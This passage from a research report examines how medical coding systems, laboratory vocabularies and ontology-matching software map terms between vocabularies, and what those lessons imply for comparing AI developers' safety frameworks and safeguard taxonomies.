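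In October 2015 the United States replaced ICD-9-CM, which had 14,567 diagnosis codes, with ICD-10-CM, which had 71,486 by 2017. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, over 90% of the links in a 2009 table for translating ICD-10-CM into ICD-9-CM were approximate rather than exact.

Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, looked for breaks in disease trends at the October 2015 coding switch. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering at least 18 million privately insured people each month. They fitted a line to the monthly share of people diagnosed in each disease category and tested whether the share jumped at the switch. The population barely changed that month, so a sudden jump almost certainly came from coding rather than changes in people's health.

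| Classification | Categories | Categories that jumped or fell by at least 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Health Organization (WHO) chapters | 19 | 0 |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) payment categories | 127 | 20 (16%) |
| Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) categories | 282 | 46 (16%) |

Heart attacks appeared to rise by 131.5% in the HHS classification but showed no meaningful change in AHRQ's category for the same condition. HHS began to count one type, called non-STEMI, as a heart attack in 2015, whereas AHRQ already did. A researcher who used only the HHS figures might have concluded that heart attacks had suddenly more than doubled.

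Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the HHS classification, while diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the patient wouldn't necessarily count as having a complication. ICD-10-CM has a single code for both, and HHS counts that code as a complication.

The WHO chapters avoided large breaks because they are broad. A code that moves from one heart category to another stays within the chapter on diseases of the circulatory system, but that chapter can't show whether heart attacks are becoming more common. A broad heading for AI safeguards would likewise still apply after most revisions of a developer's framework, but it wouldn't show what had changed.

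Ellis and colleagues didn't measure the financial effects. HHS uses its categories to move money among insurers, so a change in who counts as ill can change which insurers receive it. The effect may have been limited in this market because the system only redistributes available funds.

### Osteoarthritis and a rare disease

A mapping error also matters more when it puts a common condition in a rare category. While mapping GP records in UK Biobank, Stroganov and colleagues found 21,173 patients who apparently had disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, which are rare. The hospital records contained only 28 such patients.

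Most of the 21,173 patients actually had osteoarthritis. The published mapping table gave several ICD-10 codes for it, including one for a metabolic disorder, and the automatic process assigned them all. Once the researchers removed the wrong links, 51 patients remained.

The same mistake would have been much harder to spot if the wrong target had been another common disease. An extra 21,000 patients might look plausible in a category that already had 200,000.

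### Laboratory tests with the same name

Laboratories use a vocabulary called LOINC to identify their tests. Each code specifies up to six things about a test, including the substance it measures, the type of specimen and the method.

In *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, Lin, Vreeman and colleagues reviewed 884 tests. Four had unrelated codes and another 36 had at least one wrong element, for an error rate of 4.5%. One institution had mapped "EPI CELL-UR", meaning epithelial cells in urine, to the hormone epinephrine. The mistake was clear from the units, because the laboratory reported the results per microscope field. The true error rate was probably higher, since the records didn't have enough information to check the specimen type for 562 tests.

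Other audits found more disagreement. In *Encoding laboratory testing data*, Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022) compared the codes that five medical centres used with those the tests' manufacturers recommended, and 136 of 331 (41%) differed. Some differed in their units, and others didn't specify a method. One centre accounted for 108 of the mismatches. It hadn't given the exact models of its Roche instruments, so some of its codes may have been compared with those for the wrong test. Without that centre, 28 of 132 codes (21%) differed.

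A mismatch isn't necessarily an error. APHL's *LIDR White Paper* notes that Cholan and colleagues didn't assess whether the codes were correct, and that a less detailed code may still be valid.

Even correct codes can mislead. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) created a simulated patient in the records of a Nebraska hospital and a Texas one. For each hospital, they entered the average results that laboratories with the same instruments had obtained from a shared reference sample. Both hospitals correctly used the same LOINC code for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, but the results were 279 and 368 nanograms per millilitre.

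The difference was greater for troponin, which doctors measure to detect heart attacks. Nebraska's result was 14 picograms per millilitre and Texas's was 44.1. Each was normal by its own hospital's limit, but a doctor who judged the Texas result by Nebraska's limit of 21 might suspect a heart attack. The Texas hospital had also coded its high-sensitivity troponin test as an ordinary one. Correcting the code could make confusion more likely, because software might then treat the two results as directly comparable. The manufacturers hadn't calibrated these tests to a common standard, and neither hospital's patient records displayed the instrument or method.

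### Kinds of error and how researchers found them

Mappings can also go wrong when a vocabulary changes. Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues checked 599 patient-group definitions in OHDSI's library and found that vocabulary updates had affected 343 of them, or 57% (*Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM*, 2024).

Some of these changes were improvements. An ICD-9 code for "excessive or frequent menstruation" had originally mapped to "finding of menstrual bleeding", which was so broad that OHDSI's definition of heavy menstrual bleeding didn't include the code. An update gave the code a more specific target, which the definition did include. The code appeared nearly 30 million times in the databases available to the researchers, so the effect could be large. But the researchers didn't rerun the patient selections, and we don't know how many patients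 the update added.

The table gives an example of each kind of error.

| Error | Example | Effect | How researchers found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too coarse | Kidney disease from different kinds of diabetes shares one code | Part of a 10–23% rise in diabetes with chronic complications | Mapping the codes to SNOMED CT and back |
| Too fine | Osteoarthritis also maps to a rare metabolic disorder | 21,173 patients instead of about 50 | Comparing GP and hospital records |
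| Missing | 57 new codes for type 1 diabetes had no target | None, because the hospital hadn't used them yet | Looking for codes without a target and checking patient records |
| Same name, different meaning | Two classifications defined heart attacks differently | A 131.5% jump in only one of them | Looking for breaks in trends, then reviewing the codes |
| Out of date | A code for heavy menstrual bleeding had an old, overly broad target | Unknown number of missed patients | Comparing versions of the vocabulary |

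Mapping terms to a shared taxonomy and back needs no outside data, so this test would be easy to try on AI safeguards. A researcher could file each developer's safeguards under the shared headings, then try to recover the original terms from the headings alone. If "blocks answers" and "alerts an investigator" were both filed under "classifier", the researcher could not tell them apart, and the heading would be too coarse for anyone studying whether dangerous answers reach users.

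This check can miss false matches, however. If a mapping table linked epithelial cells to epinephrine in both directions, the term would come back unchanged and the match would appear correct. Lin and colleagues caught that error because they had the units of the results. The equivalent evidence for an AI safeguard would be a description of what it does or its test results, which developers often don't publish.

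Checking every link like this takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the most common terms. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* describes an audit that examined the 200 most common names in each type of record and graded mismatches by their potential effect on studies. AI safeguards appear in only a few documents, so the potential effect on the comparison is probably a better guide than frequency to which links to check first.

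## How well does software match vocabularies?

People can't check every link by hand, but programs called matchers can compare thousands of terms in under a minute. Matchers do very well when two vocabularies describe the same things in similar words. They do worse when organizations have defined terms for their own purposes, and much worse when the correct relation between two terms is "narrower" or "overlapping" rather than "equal".

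### How a matcher works

Suppose a matcher has to compare two developers' lists of safeguards. It would usually work in three stages:

1. It looks for candidates by comparing names and listed synonyms. Older programs look for identical or similar spellings. Some newer ones convert each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for terms whose numbers are close together. Either method might pair "output filters" with "input and output filters", but also with "training-data filters".
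2. It checks the candidates against the structure of the vocabularies, because terms that match should have similar neighbours. If one list puts "output filters" under "deployment" and the other puts "training-data filters" under "data preparation", a match becomes less likely.
3. It gives each remaining pair a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and keeps the pairs above a threshold. Some matchers also remove pairs that would make the combined vocabulary contradict itself.

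The choice of confidence threshold can matter a lot. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on vocabularies for the circular economy, which is about reusing materials and products. A matcher called Matcha proposed 39 correct mappings and 222 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.9, it kept all 39 correct mappings and only 46 of the wrong ones. But the organizers found the best threshold by comparing Matcha's scores with the answers, which someone matching safeguards for the first time wouldn't have. Also, every mapping with the highest confidence score was wrong.

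All four matchers in that test made false matches between terms that shared a word. A matcher's results can also depend entirely on names rather than structure. In a test on records that link drugs, genes and side effects, a long-established matcher called LogMap produced no mappings between records without names. It produced mappings once the organizers added names, but changing the drugs and genes in a record then made no difference.

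### Anatomy, conferences and product catalogues

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) gives every matcher the same pairs of vocabularies and scores the results against a reference alignment, using the precision, recall and F1 defined earlier. The scores below come from its 2025 campaign, in which 20 systems took part in 12 tracks. OAEI scheduled its next results for 30 September 2026 (*2026 Campaign*, 2026), so newer scores may replace some of these.

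| Track | What the vocabularies describe | Best F1 | F1 from matching identical names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomy | Mouse and human anatomy | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Conference | The organization of academic conferences | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Beyond Equivalence | Products, diseases, groceries and other subjects | 0.19, or 0.20 with partial credit | Not reported |

Anatomy is the easiest of these because most matching body parts have the same name in both vocabularies. A simple program that matched only identical names found 62% of the right mappings, and 99.7% of its proposals were right. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that people had harmonized the two vocabularies by hand, which left many matches that a comparison of spellings can find. Matcha, which had the best F1, found 82% of the mappings whose names differed. But OAEI (2025) reports that Matcha's top score was the same as in 2024, and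 Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a plateau across the long-running tracks.

The conference track has seven vocabularies, which make 21 pairs. When the simple program matched identical names here, 76% of its proposals were right, so about one in four was wrong, compared with one in 300 for anatomy. Each conference decides for itself what counts as a "session" or a "participant", whereas "liver" means the same organ in any anatomy vocabulary.

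The best matcher on this track depends on how precision and recall are weighted. ALIN had the highest F1, 0.65, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68. LogMap's F1 was 0.64, with higher precision (0.76) and lower recall (0.56). Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also report F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. LogMap scored 0.71 on that measure. ALIN scored 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 for matching identical names. F0.5 is probably more suitable for comparing AI developers' vocabularies if false matches do more harm than missed ones.

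Both tracks mainly test whether software can find equal terms. OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025) introduces a track that also covers the other four relations in Euzenat's scheme. Five of its ten pairs come from industrial product catalogues, which often divide the same goods in different ways. In one pair, the reference alignment has 255 equal terms, 1,627 that are broader or narrower, and 17,738 that overlap. A matcher that found all 255 equal terms and nothing else would have a recall of about 1%.

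OAEI scored this track in two ways. Strict scoring counts only the exact mapping in the reference as correct, and the best mean F1 was 0.19, from a biomedical version of LogMap. The other method gives partial credit. Suppose the right target for a product is "hot drinks", which contains coffee and tea, and a matcher returns "drinks", which contains coffee, tea, juice and water. Its recall is 1 because "drinks" includes both right items, but its precision is 0.5 because half the items are wrong, so its F1 is 0.67. With partial credit, the best mean F1 was still only 0.20, from LogMap. On the product catalogues alone, the best partial-credit score was 0.13.

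These scores are low partly because most of the matchers weren't designed for the task. According to OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation*, only one of the five, MDMapper, also captured broader, narrower and overlapping terms to any real extent. MDMapper did best on the product catalogues but scored only 0.13, so producing these relations was not enough to get them right.

Safety vocabularies resemble the conference track in their subject, because they name things that organizations invent. They also resemble the Beyond Equivalence track in how their terms relate, since at least five of the six pairs of biological and chemical thresholds compared earlier weren't equal. A matcher's score of 0.94 on anatomy is therefore little reason to trust it with safety frameworks.

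Safety vocabularies are small enough for people to check every match that software proposes. But small vocabularies can still be hard for software to match. OAEI's digital humanities track uses vocabularies from archaeology and related fields, mostly with fewer than 1,000 terms, and the best mean F1 was 0.64. Safety frameworks are also prose documents, so a matcher's second stage would not have the ready-made hierarchy that all these tests provide.

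### A language model as judge

Language models can read definitions and context as well as names, so they might be able to do some of the checking. Lushnei and colleagues tried this by asking a language model to judge only the mappings that LogMap listed as uncertain. In one prompt, they asked whether "alveolus epithelium", in the category "lung epithelium", meant the same thing as "Alveolar_Epithelium", in the category "Epithelium".

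Researchers tested GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Google's Gemini Flash on nine pairs of biomedical vocabularies, using six styles of prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a prompt in ordinary English that included synonyms. On average, it accepted 82% of the right mappings (its sensitivity) and rejected 73% of the wrong ones (its specificity). On these difficult pairs, LogMap's own decisions accepted 85% of the right mappings but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones.

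LogMap's overall results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge were similar to its results with a simulated expert who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Lushnei and colleagues didn't test any people, and we can infer little about real experts from the simulated one. It makes mistakes at random, whereas a person would probably make more of them on the hardest pairs.

The judge had a small effect on the complete set of mappings. LogMap's mean F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749, because precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 while recall fell slightly. LogMap had already decided the easier pairs, and the judge couldn't approve mappings that LogMap hadn't proposed. On one pair of vocabularies, the judge rejected more than half of the correct mappings it checked, and F1 fell from 0.710 to 0.694.

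The reference alignments are public, so the models might have seen them during training. Lushnei and colleagues checked by giving a model only the terms' identification codes, and it did no better than chance. The model therefore probably hadn't memorized the answer files for that test, though it may still have read elsewhere that two named terms match.

OAEI's experiments with simulated experts show how much an unreliable expert can worsen the matches. The matching systems ALIN and LogMap matched the conference vocabularies with and without an expert to consult.

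| Simulated expert | ALIN's F1 | LogMap's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Never wrong | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 |

A perfect expert improved ALIN's results a great deal, but an expert who was wrong 20% of the time made them worse than using no expert. This happened because ALIN submitted more than 500 pairs to the expert, and most of them were wrong matches. Even a fairly small error rate on those pairs produced more false matches than there were correct ones to find. At a 20% error rate, only 36% of the expert's "yes" answers to ALIN were correct. LogMap submitted fewer than half as many pairs, and the errors hurt its results much less.

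The same problem could arise with safety frameworks. In the study by Lushnei and colleagues, about half of the mappings given to the model were correct. Suppose instead that a matcher is unsure about 100 pairs of safeguards and only 10 of them are correct. A judge with Gemini's average rates would accept about 8 of the correct pairs and 24 of the 90 wrong ones, so three quarters of the pairs it accepted would be wrong. A taxonomist could still use such a judge to shorten the list if a person checked the remaining pairs.

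### Finding a broader term

Sorting safeguards under a taxonomy's headings mostly means finding the right broader term. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task in *AgentMap*. Their system looks in another vocabulary for a term with the same meaning and, if it finds none, for the closest broader one. They tried it on three pairs of medical vocabularies and one pair about food and health, mainly with GPT-4.1-mini.

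When the target vocabulary had an equivalent term, the system found it in 75–98% of cases. When the correct match was a broader term, the system found that term in only 17–51% of cases. Much of its success with broader terms came from moving up the target vocabulary's hierarchy level by level. Without this step, its accuracy on one pair of medical vocabularies fell from 35% to 15%.

Song and colleagues created the questions about broader terms by removing a term's equivalent from the target vocabulary and treating the category directly above it as the answer. A system that chose a category two levels up was marked wrong, even though that category was correct too. A safety taxonomy would also give the system far fewer categories to choose from. For both reasons, the scores for broader terms probably underestimate how well the same model would sort safeguards. But the gap between the scores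 on the two kinds of question suggests that a good score on equivalent terms is weak evidence that a model can put terms in the right category.

### The same name with a different meaning

Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, tested whether language models would be misled when terms in different vocabularies share a name. The test used the Information Exchange Standard (IES), which British defence and security agencies use to share data, and two other vocabularies. Each of the 12 questions gave the model an IES term and asked it to choose the best match in one of the other two vocabularies or say that there was none.

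Rovai tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, and a version of it with extra training on IES. The original answered 6 of the 12 questions correctly, and the version with extra training answered 7. Both models and LogMap wrongly matched "event" in IES with "event" in HQDM, a data model for Britain's planned network of digital replicas of buildings and infrastructure. The right match was "activity", because an IES event lasts for some time and has participants, while an HQDM event is an instant with no duration.

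Twelve questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. Rovai also chose the links behind the answer key by hand, and some of the answers depend on philosophical distinctions. For instance, both models matched "entity" with "entity" in the third vocabulary, but Rovai's answer was "history", because IES treats an object as everything that happens to it over its lifetime. The "event" example is more convincing because the two definitions plainly conflict. A model that made this mistake could also match "Critical" at OpenAI with "Critical" at Google.

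None of the models in these three studies was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the evidence on how much a better model would help is mixed. On the anatomy test, Lushnei and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 32% of the wrong mappings, Gemini 2.0 Flash 41% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%. Song and colleagues found little difference between two Qwen2.5 models, although one was more than twice the size of the other. The Gemini comparison is the better guide, because today's models differ from those in the studies by much more than size. The error rates above are probably too high for current models, but it would take testing to establish that the errors have disappeared.

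### Two logical tests

Logical tests can find some bad mappings without a list of correct ones. OAEI (2025) applies two such tests to the vocabulary that software produces by combining two others through a set of mappings.

The consistency test checks for categories that can no longer have any members. Suppose nothing in one vocabulary can be both a filter and a training method, and a matcher equates Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", which are filters, with training on its "Constitution". No safeguard could belong to the combined category, because it would have to be both a filter and a training method.

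The conservativity test checks whether mappings imply anything new about one of the original vocabularies. In 2025, several sets of mappings implied that every session chair is a speaker, which the vocabulary containing both terms doesn't imply. This could happen if a matcher equated "session chair" with a term that the other vocabulary places under "speaker". The mappings would then have changed the meaning of a vocabulary they were only supposed to connect to another.

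The matchers' results on the conference track differed much more on these tests than on F1.

| Matcher | F1 | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALIN | 0.65 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 136 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |

ALIN and LogMap have almost the same F1, but ALIN's mappings created 107 consistency violations and LogMap's created none. LogMap checks for such conflicts while it works. LSMatch also did well on both tests, partly because it produced fewer mappings that could conflict. It found only 41% of the right ones.

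The organizers warn that some conservativity violations may be correct statements that the original vocabulary left out. One of the most frequent violations implies that every invited speaker is a conference participant, which is probably true, while another implies that every record of attendance is a city, which is certainly false. Someone has to read the violations to tell which are errors, so the totals are more useful for deciding what to check than for ranking matchers.

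Rovai shows that a few mappings can badly damage a merged vocabulary. An expert had linked 13 IES terms to HQDM terms, and Rovai treated every link as "equal". The merged vocabulary was "consistent", but 100 IES categories, including "Witness", "Customer" and "Accused", could no longer have members. The merge also produced 218 conservativity violations.

The merged vocabulary could pass because "consistency" has two meanings. Rovai calls a vocabulary consistent if all its statements could be true together, even if many of its categories have to be empty. OAEI's consistency test counts those empty categories, but Rovai classes them as a failure of "coherence". A reader who assumed the two papers meant the same test would think Rovai's merge had passed OAEI's.

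All 100 empty categories came from one link. It connected a term in IES to "participant" in HQDM, one of 39 categories that HQDM's own statements had already made impossible to fill. The link made every category that depended on the IES term impossible to fill as well.

Rovai repaired the mappings by changing their type instead of deleting them. A program tried each link in both directions and kept only those that passed the two tests. Of the ten links between categories, five remained "equal", four became "narrower", and one moved to a broader target. The repaired mappings had no new empty categories and no conservativity violations. For example, HQDM counts activities as "individuals", while IES keeps events separate from "entities". Equating "entity" with "individual" would have made every arrest an entity in IES, but a "narrower" link doesn't imply this.

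A mapping can pass these tests and still be wrong. The program can find conflicts only with rules formally written into the vocabularies, and IES has no rule that any two of its categories are unrelated. Rovai found that equating an IES "entity" with a "material entity" in the third vocabulary caused no empty categories when it was the only link, but left 101 empty when combined with three other links. Anyone using these tests should therefore apply them to the whole set of mappings, not one link at a time.

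Developers' safety frameworks contain no formal statements for such a program to use. A taxonomist would have to add them, for example by recording which categories of safeguard can't overlap. Even a few such statements would let software catch false matches like the one between Constitutional Classifiers and constitutional training.

### When the answer key is in doubt

On the conference track's original reference alignment, ALIN, LogMap and Matcha all score 0.68. The table above uses a later version, which the organizers extended and then corrected to remove conservativity violations. On that version, the same three matchers score between 0.63 and 0.65. Changing the reference lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.05, more than the 0.012 that Lushnei and colleagues gained on other tests by adding a language model.

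OAEI (2026) supplies both a repaired and an unrepaired reference for each pair in a new track on defence vocabularies, so evaluators can see how much of a matcher's score depends on the repairs.

People also disagree about mappings that a reference lists as correct. In 2014 Michelle Cheatham and Pascal Hitzler published a version of OAEI's conference reference that records this disagreement. It scores each mapping by the share of people in a group who accepted it. Some mappings that the original treated as certain scored close to 0. The group voted only on mappings already in the reference, so it couldn't add missing ones.

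OAEI uses these scores in two ways. The majority method keeps a mapping only if at least half the group accepted it. The graded method gives more weight to mappings that more people accepted. If 85% of the group accepted a mapping and a matcher's confidence in it is 0.40, the matcher gets 0.34 of a correct answer (0.85 × 0.40) and 0.45 of a miss (0.85 − 0.40).

| Matcher | F1, original reference | F1, majority method | F1, graded method |
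| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALIN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| LogMapLt | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The best and worst matchers differ by 0.11 on the original reference, but by only 0.04 with either of the other methods. LSMatch gains the most, probably because it finds mainly obvious matches, which people tend to agree on. Much of the apparent difference between matchers therefore comes from mappings that people dispute.

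A reference can also leave out correct mappings, and a matcher that finds one of them gets a lower precision score. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2027), in *Crowd-OM*, report that matchers built on language models often propose mappings that the references don't contain. Someone would have to check these mappings to know how many are errors, so the matchers' published scores may be too low.

Qiang and colleagues propose asking a large online group to vote on the disputed mappings. Each person would also answer some questions with known answers, and the votes of those who did well would count more. In simulations with 100 voters, this weighting helped most when 10% to 60% of the group were experts. They haven't yet shown that the weighting works as well with real people, who may share the same misunderstandings.

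They also argue that a reference alignment can't be permanent. "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but an Australian researcher may well use it for the National Computational Infrastructure. Their system lets people change their answers and puts a date on the result. A reference alignment for safety frameworks would need dates too, because developers redefine terms such as "ASL-3".

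## What is lost and gained when several terms become one?

Once people or software have matched two terms, somebody still has to decide whether to replace both with a single term. Merging makes documents easier to search and compare, but a reader who sees only the merged term can't tell which term the developer used. Information theory can measure that loss, but the measure doesn't account for how much each distinction matters for safety.

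### The loss in bits

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a source term S can take several values, each with its own probability p, its entropy is:

H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p

Let T be the merged term. H(S|T) is the uncertainty about S that remains once a reader knows T. If every source term belongs to exactly one merged term, then:

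H(S|T) = H(S) − H(T)

Suppose twelve AI deployments each list one main safeguard, using four terms between them, and a taxonomist merges these into two.

| Source term | Deployments | Merged term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 6 | Safety training |
| Safety fine-tuning | 3 | Safety training |
| Real-time blocking | 2 | Monitoring |
| Next-day review | 1 | Monitoring |

The source terms have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12, so H(S) = 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.30 = 1.73 bits. The merged terms have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so H(T) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. Merging therefore loses 0.92 bits, more than half of the original information.

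The same formula can be applied to a real taxonomy. Identifying one of the 831 safeguards that Saeri and colleagues collected takes log₂ 831, or 9.7 bits. By their counts, a reader who knows only the subcategory still lacks about 5.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among nearly 50 equally likely safeguards. Some of that missing information is only differences in wording, since different documents recommend similar things. The database also keeps the original names, so the loss affects only people who work from the headings.

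### What bits leave out

In the example, merging "refusal training" with "safety fine-tuning" accounts for 0.69 of the lost bits, while merging "real-time blocking" with "next-day review" accounts for only 0.23. The second loss is probably more serious, because the two training terms may well name the same method, but only real-time blocking can keep a dangerous answer from a user.

We can include this by giving each mistake a weight for how serious it is. A reader who always guesses the more common source term will be wrong about three deployments under "safety training" and one under "monitoring". If confusing the training terms has a weight of 1 and mistaking a review for a block has a weight of 50, the totals are 3 and 50. These weights are invented, and people would disagree about the real ones, but any sensible choice has to depend on what the reader wants to know. In the Charlson study,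 translating the code lists barely changed patients' average scores but raised the number of patients counted as having dementia by up to 40%.

Entropy also measures uncertainty rather than error, and the subtraction above works only if the taxonomist has classified every term correctly. A reader who relies on a false match may feel quite certain and still be wrong.

### Same heading, different strength

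Merging terms can also lead readers to assume that safeguards under one heading are equally strong. If one developer's "content filter" lets through 1% of dangerous requests and another's lets through 40%, a table that only lists headings will still show the same tick for both.

Readers may also mistakenly treat safeguards that share a term as interchangeable. If one developer has both real-time blocking and next-day review, a table with one entry for "monitoring" makes the second look redundant. Whether it is redundant depends on how often the two miss the same attacks, which the shared entry doesn't show. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when they always miss the same ones.

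Even an "exact match" in a formal mapping is weaker than it sounds. SKOS, a widely used vocabulary for linking terms, has a link of that name. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) defines it to mean that people can use two terms interchangeably across many information retrieval applications. Two filters could meet this definition because anyone searching for one would want to find the other, yet differ greatly in how many attacks they stop.

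### What merging makes possible

Better search is the easiest gain to get. A reader who looks up "content filters" in a merged index also finds the pages on "guardrails". The match can be fairly loose, since an irrelevant result wastes only a minute or two of reading.

Merging terms could also let researchers pool evidence about what works. Suppose five developers each test a filter with 200 attacks, and 10% get through. Each test alone has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while pooling all 1,000 attacks reduces it to about 2. This helps only if the filters and the attacks are similar. If one filter lets through 2% and another 40%, the average doesn't describe either filter. The MIT taxonomy doesn't yet offer pooled evidence, because Saeri and colleagues didn't evaluate how effective the safeguards are.

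Saeri and colleagues found gaps that would be hard to notice by reading documents one at a time. Only 3 of their 13 documents mention protections against conflicts of interest, such as limits on shareholder pressure, and only 5 mention staged deployment. The researchers caution that such safeguards may be neglected or just rarely written about. An empty cell in a table is similarly ambiguous, because the coder may have considered a match and rejected it, or may never have looked for one. Matentzoglu and colleagues recommend recording rejected matches so that users can tell which happened.

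The saving in translation work is larger and easier to calculate. Mapping n vocabularies directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings, while mapping each to a hub takes n. For 12 vocabularies, that is 66 direct mappings or 12 hub mappings. A thirteenth developer would add 12 direct mappings but only one to the hub. Revising one of the 12 vocabularies also means rechecking 11 direct mappings, but only one hub mapping. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in five months, so keeping up with that company alone would have required 55 rechecks without a hub and 5 with one.

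A hub adds a second step to every translation, and in the UK Biobank study, translating through the hub did clearly worse than translating directly. Hubs can work if people maintain them. The Mondo disease ontology connects several disease vocabularies, and its curators make sure that no outside term maps to more than one Mondo term. They use software that takes candidate links, each with a type and a probability, and finds the combination most likely to be right.

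When mappings don't record how terms are related, following a chain of them quickly leads to wrong matches. Matentzoglu and colleagues looked up "free limb", a term from an anatomy vocabulary, in a service that follows links between vocabularies. One step away they found a single good match, "limb". Two steps away they found seven more terms, including an obsolete one and "extremities", which usually means hands or feet. The link from "limb" to "extremities" meant only that the terms were related, but the service didn't store this.

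### One pair of safeguards in a single taxonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI both call some of their safeguards classifiers. Those in Anthropic's 2024 plan read prompts and answers and can stop an answer partway, while those OpenAI announced in 2026 read a model's activations and are meant to raise an alert within half an hour.

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy would put both classifiers under detection and intervention, and a reader who sees only that heading can't tell which one can stop an answer. The MIT taxonomy would probably separate them, which preserves this difference but obscures that both automatically detect dangerous activity.

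A single taxonomy takes the least work to build and read, because a coder makes one decision per safeguard. It fails when a question requires grouping safeguards differently from its headings, and no set of headings avoids this for every question. Changing a heading later also means rechecking everything filed under it.

### The same pair with typed links

The most developed method for typed links between safeguards comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) ask coders to write down, before they begin, who will use the mapping and why. In one style of mapping, the coder chooses among five relations much like Euzenat's, with "intersects with" for overlap. The coder also records, as a rationale, whether the comparison concerns the safeguards' wording, their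 meaning or the results of putting them into practice.

Whether two requirements count as equal can depend on the rationale for comparing them, such as wording or meaning. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both call for organizations to manage identities and credentials, in nearly identical sentences, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people. NIST recorded them as equal.

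A coder using NIST's method to compare the two classifiers' results would probably choose "intersects with", because both detect dangerous activity, but only Anthropic's can cut off an answer and only OpenAI's reads the model's activations. In Euzenat's scheme the two would be unrelated, because a classifier that reads only text isn't one that reads activations. The links differ because NIST compares the content of two descriptions, whereas Euzenat compares the things they describe. People who combine links from both methods would therefore have to translate the link types too.

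A bigger weakness is that "intersects with" doesn't specify what the two safeguards share. Scarfone and colleagues note that software can convert NIST's other set relations into a more informative style, but that a person must re-examine each intersecting pair. They recommend set relations mainly for documents with few such pairs. Safety frameworks don't fit that description well, since at least three of the six pairs of biological and chemical thresholds compared earlier overlap.

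The more informative style records how one item helps to achieve another and whether something else could replace it. An "example of" link means there are other ways to reach the goal, and an "integral to" link means the goal can't be reached without this item. Both classifiers would be examples of ways to detect dangerous activity. But OpenAI's half-hour alert couldn't replace Anthropic's classifier if the goal is to stop a dangerous answer before the user has all of it.

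SSSOM, the standard that Matentzoglu and colleagues describe, is a table format for publishing links like these. In the 2022 version, every row had to give the two terms, their relation and the matching method. Up to 34 other fields could hold details such as the coder's identity, the date, the version of each source and a confidence score. Mapping Commons, the project that maintains SSSOM, points out that SKOS has link types but no place for confidence or a link's history. Its *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* includes a sample row that matches "apple" in one food vocabulary to "apple (whole)" in another, with a confidence of 0.95. In a comment, the coder explains why a different target, which would have included sliced apples, was not the best choice. For safeguards, the date and source version would have shown that links to Anthropic's old weapons thresholds were out of date.

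Two terms can also have the same meaning but take different kinds of values. *Aligning Standards Communities for Omics Biodiversity Data* describes an SSSOM mapping between two biodiversity standards in which closely related terms required values in different formats. The group that made the mapping proposed extra fields to record those differences. Developers might similarly agree on what "filter performance" means while one reports the share of attacks blocked and another reports the hours testers needed to get past the filter.

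Typed links require many more comparisons than shared headings. If 12 developers have 20 safeguards each, comparing every safeguard with every other developer's would take 26,400 judgments (66 pairs of developers × 20 × 20). Comparing each safeguard with 23 shared headings would take 5,520 (12 × 20 × 23). Coders could dismiss most pairs at a glance, and Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships. Recording so few saves a lot of work, but a missing link then no longer means two safeguards are unrelated.

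### The same pair described by attributes

Another approach is to describe each safeguard by its properties instead of relating it to other safeguards.

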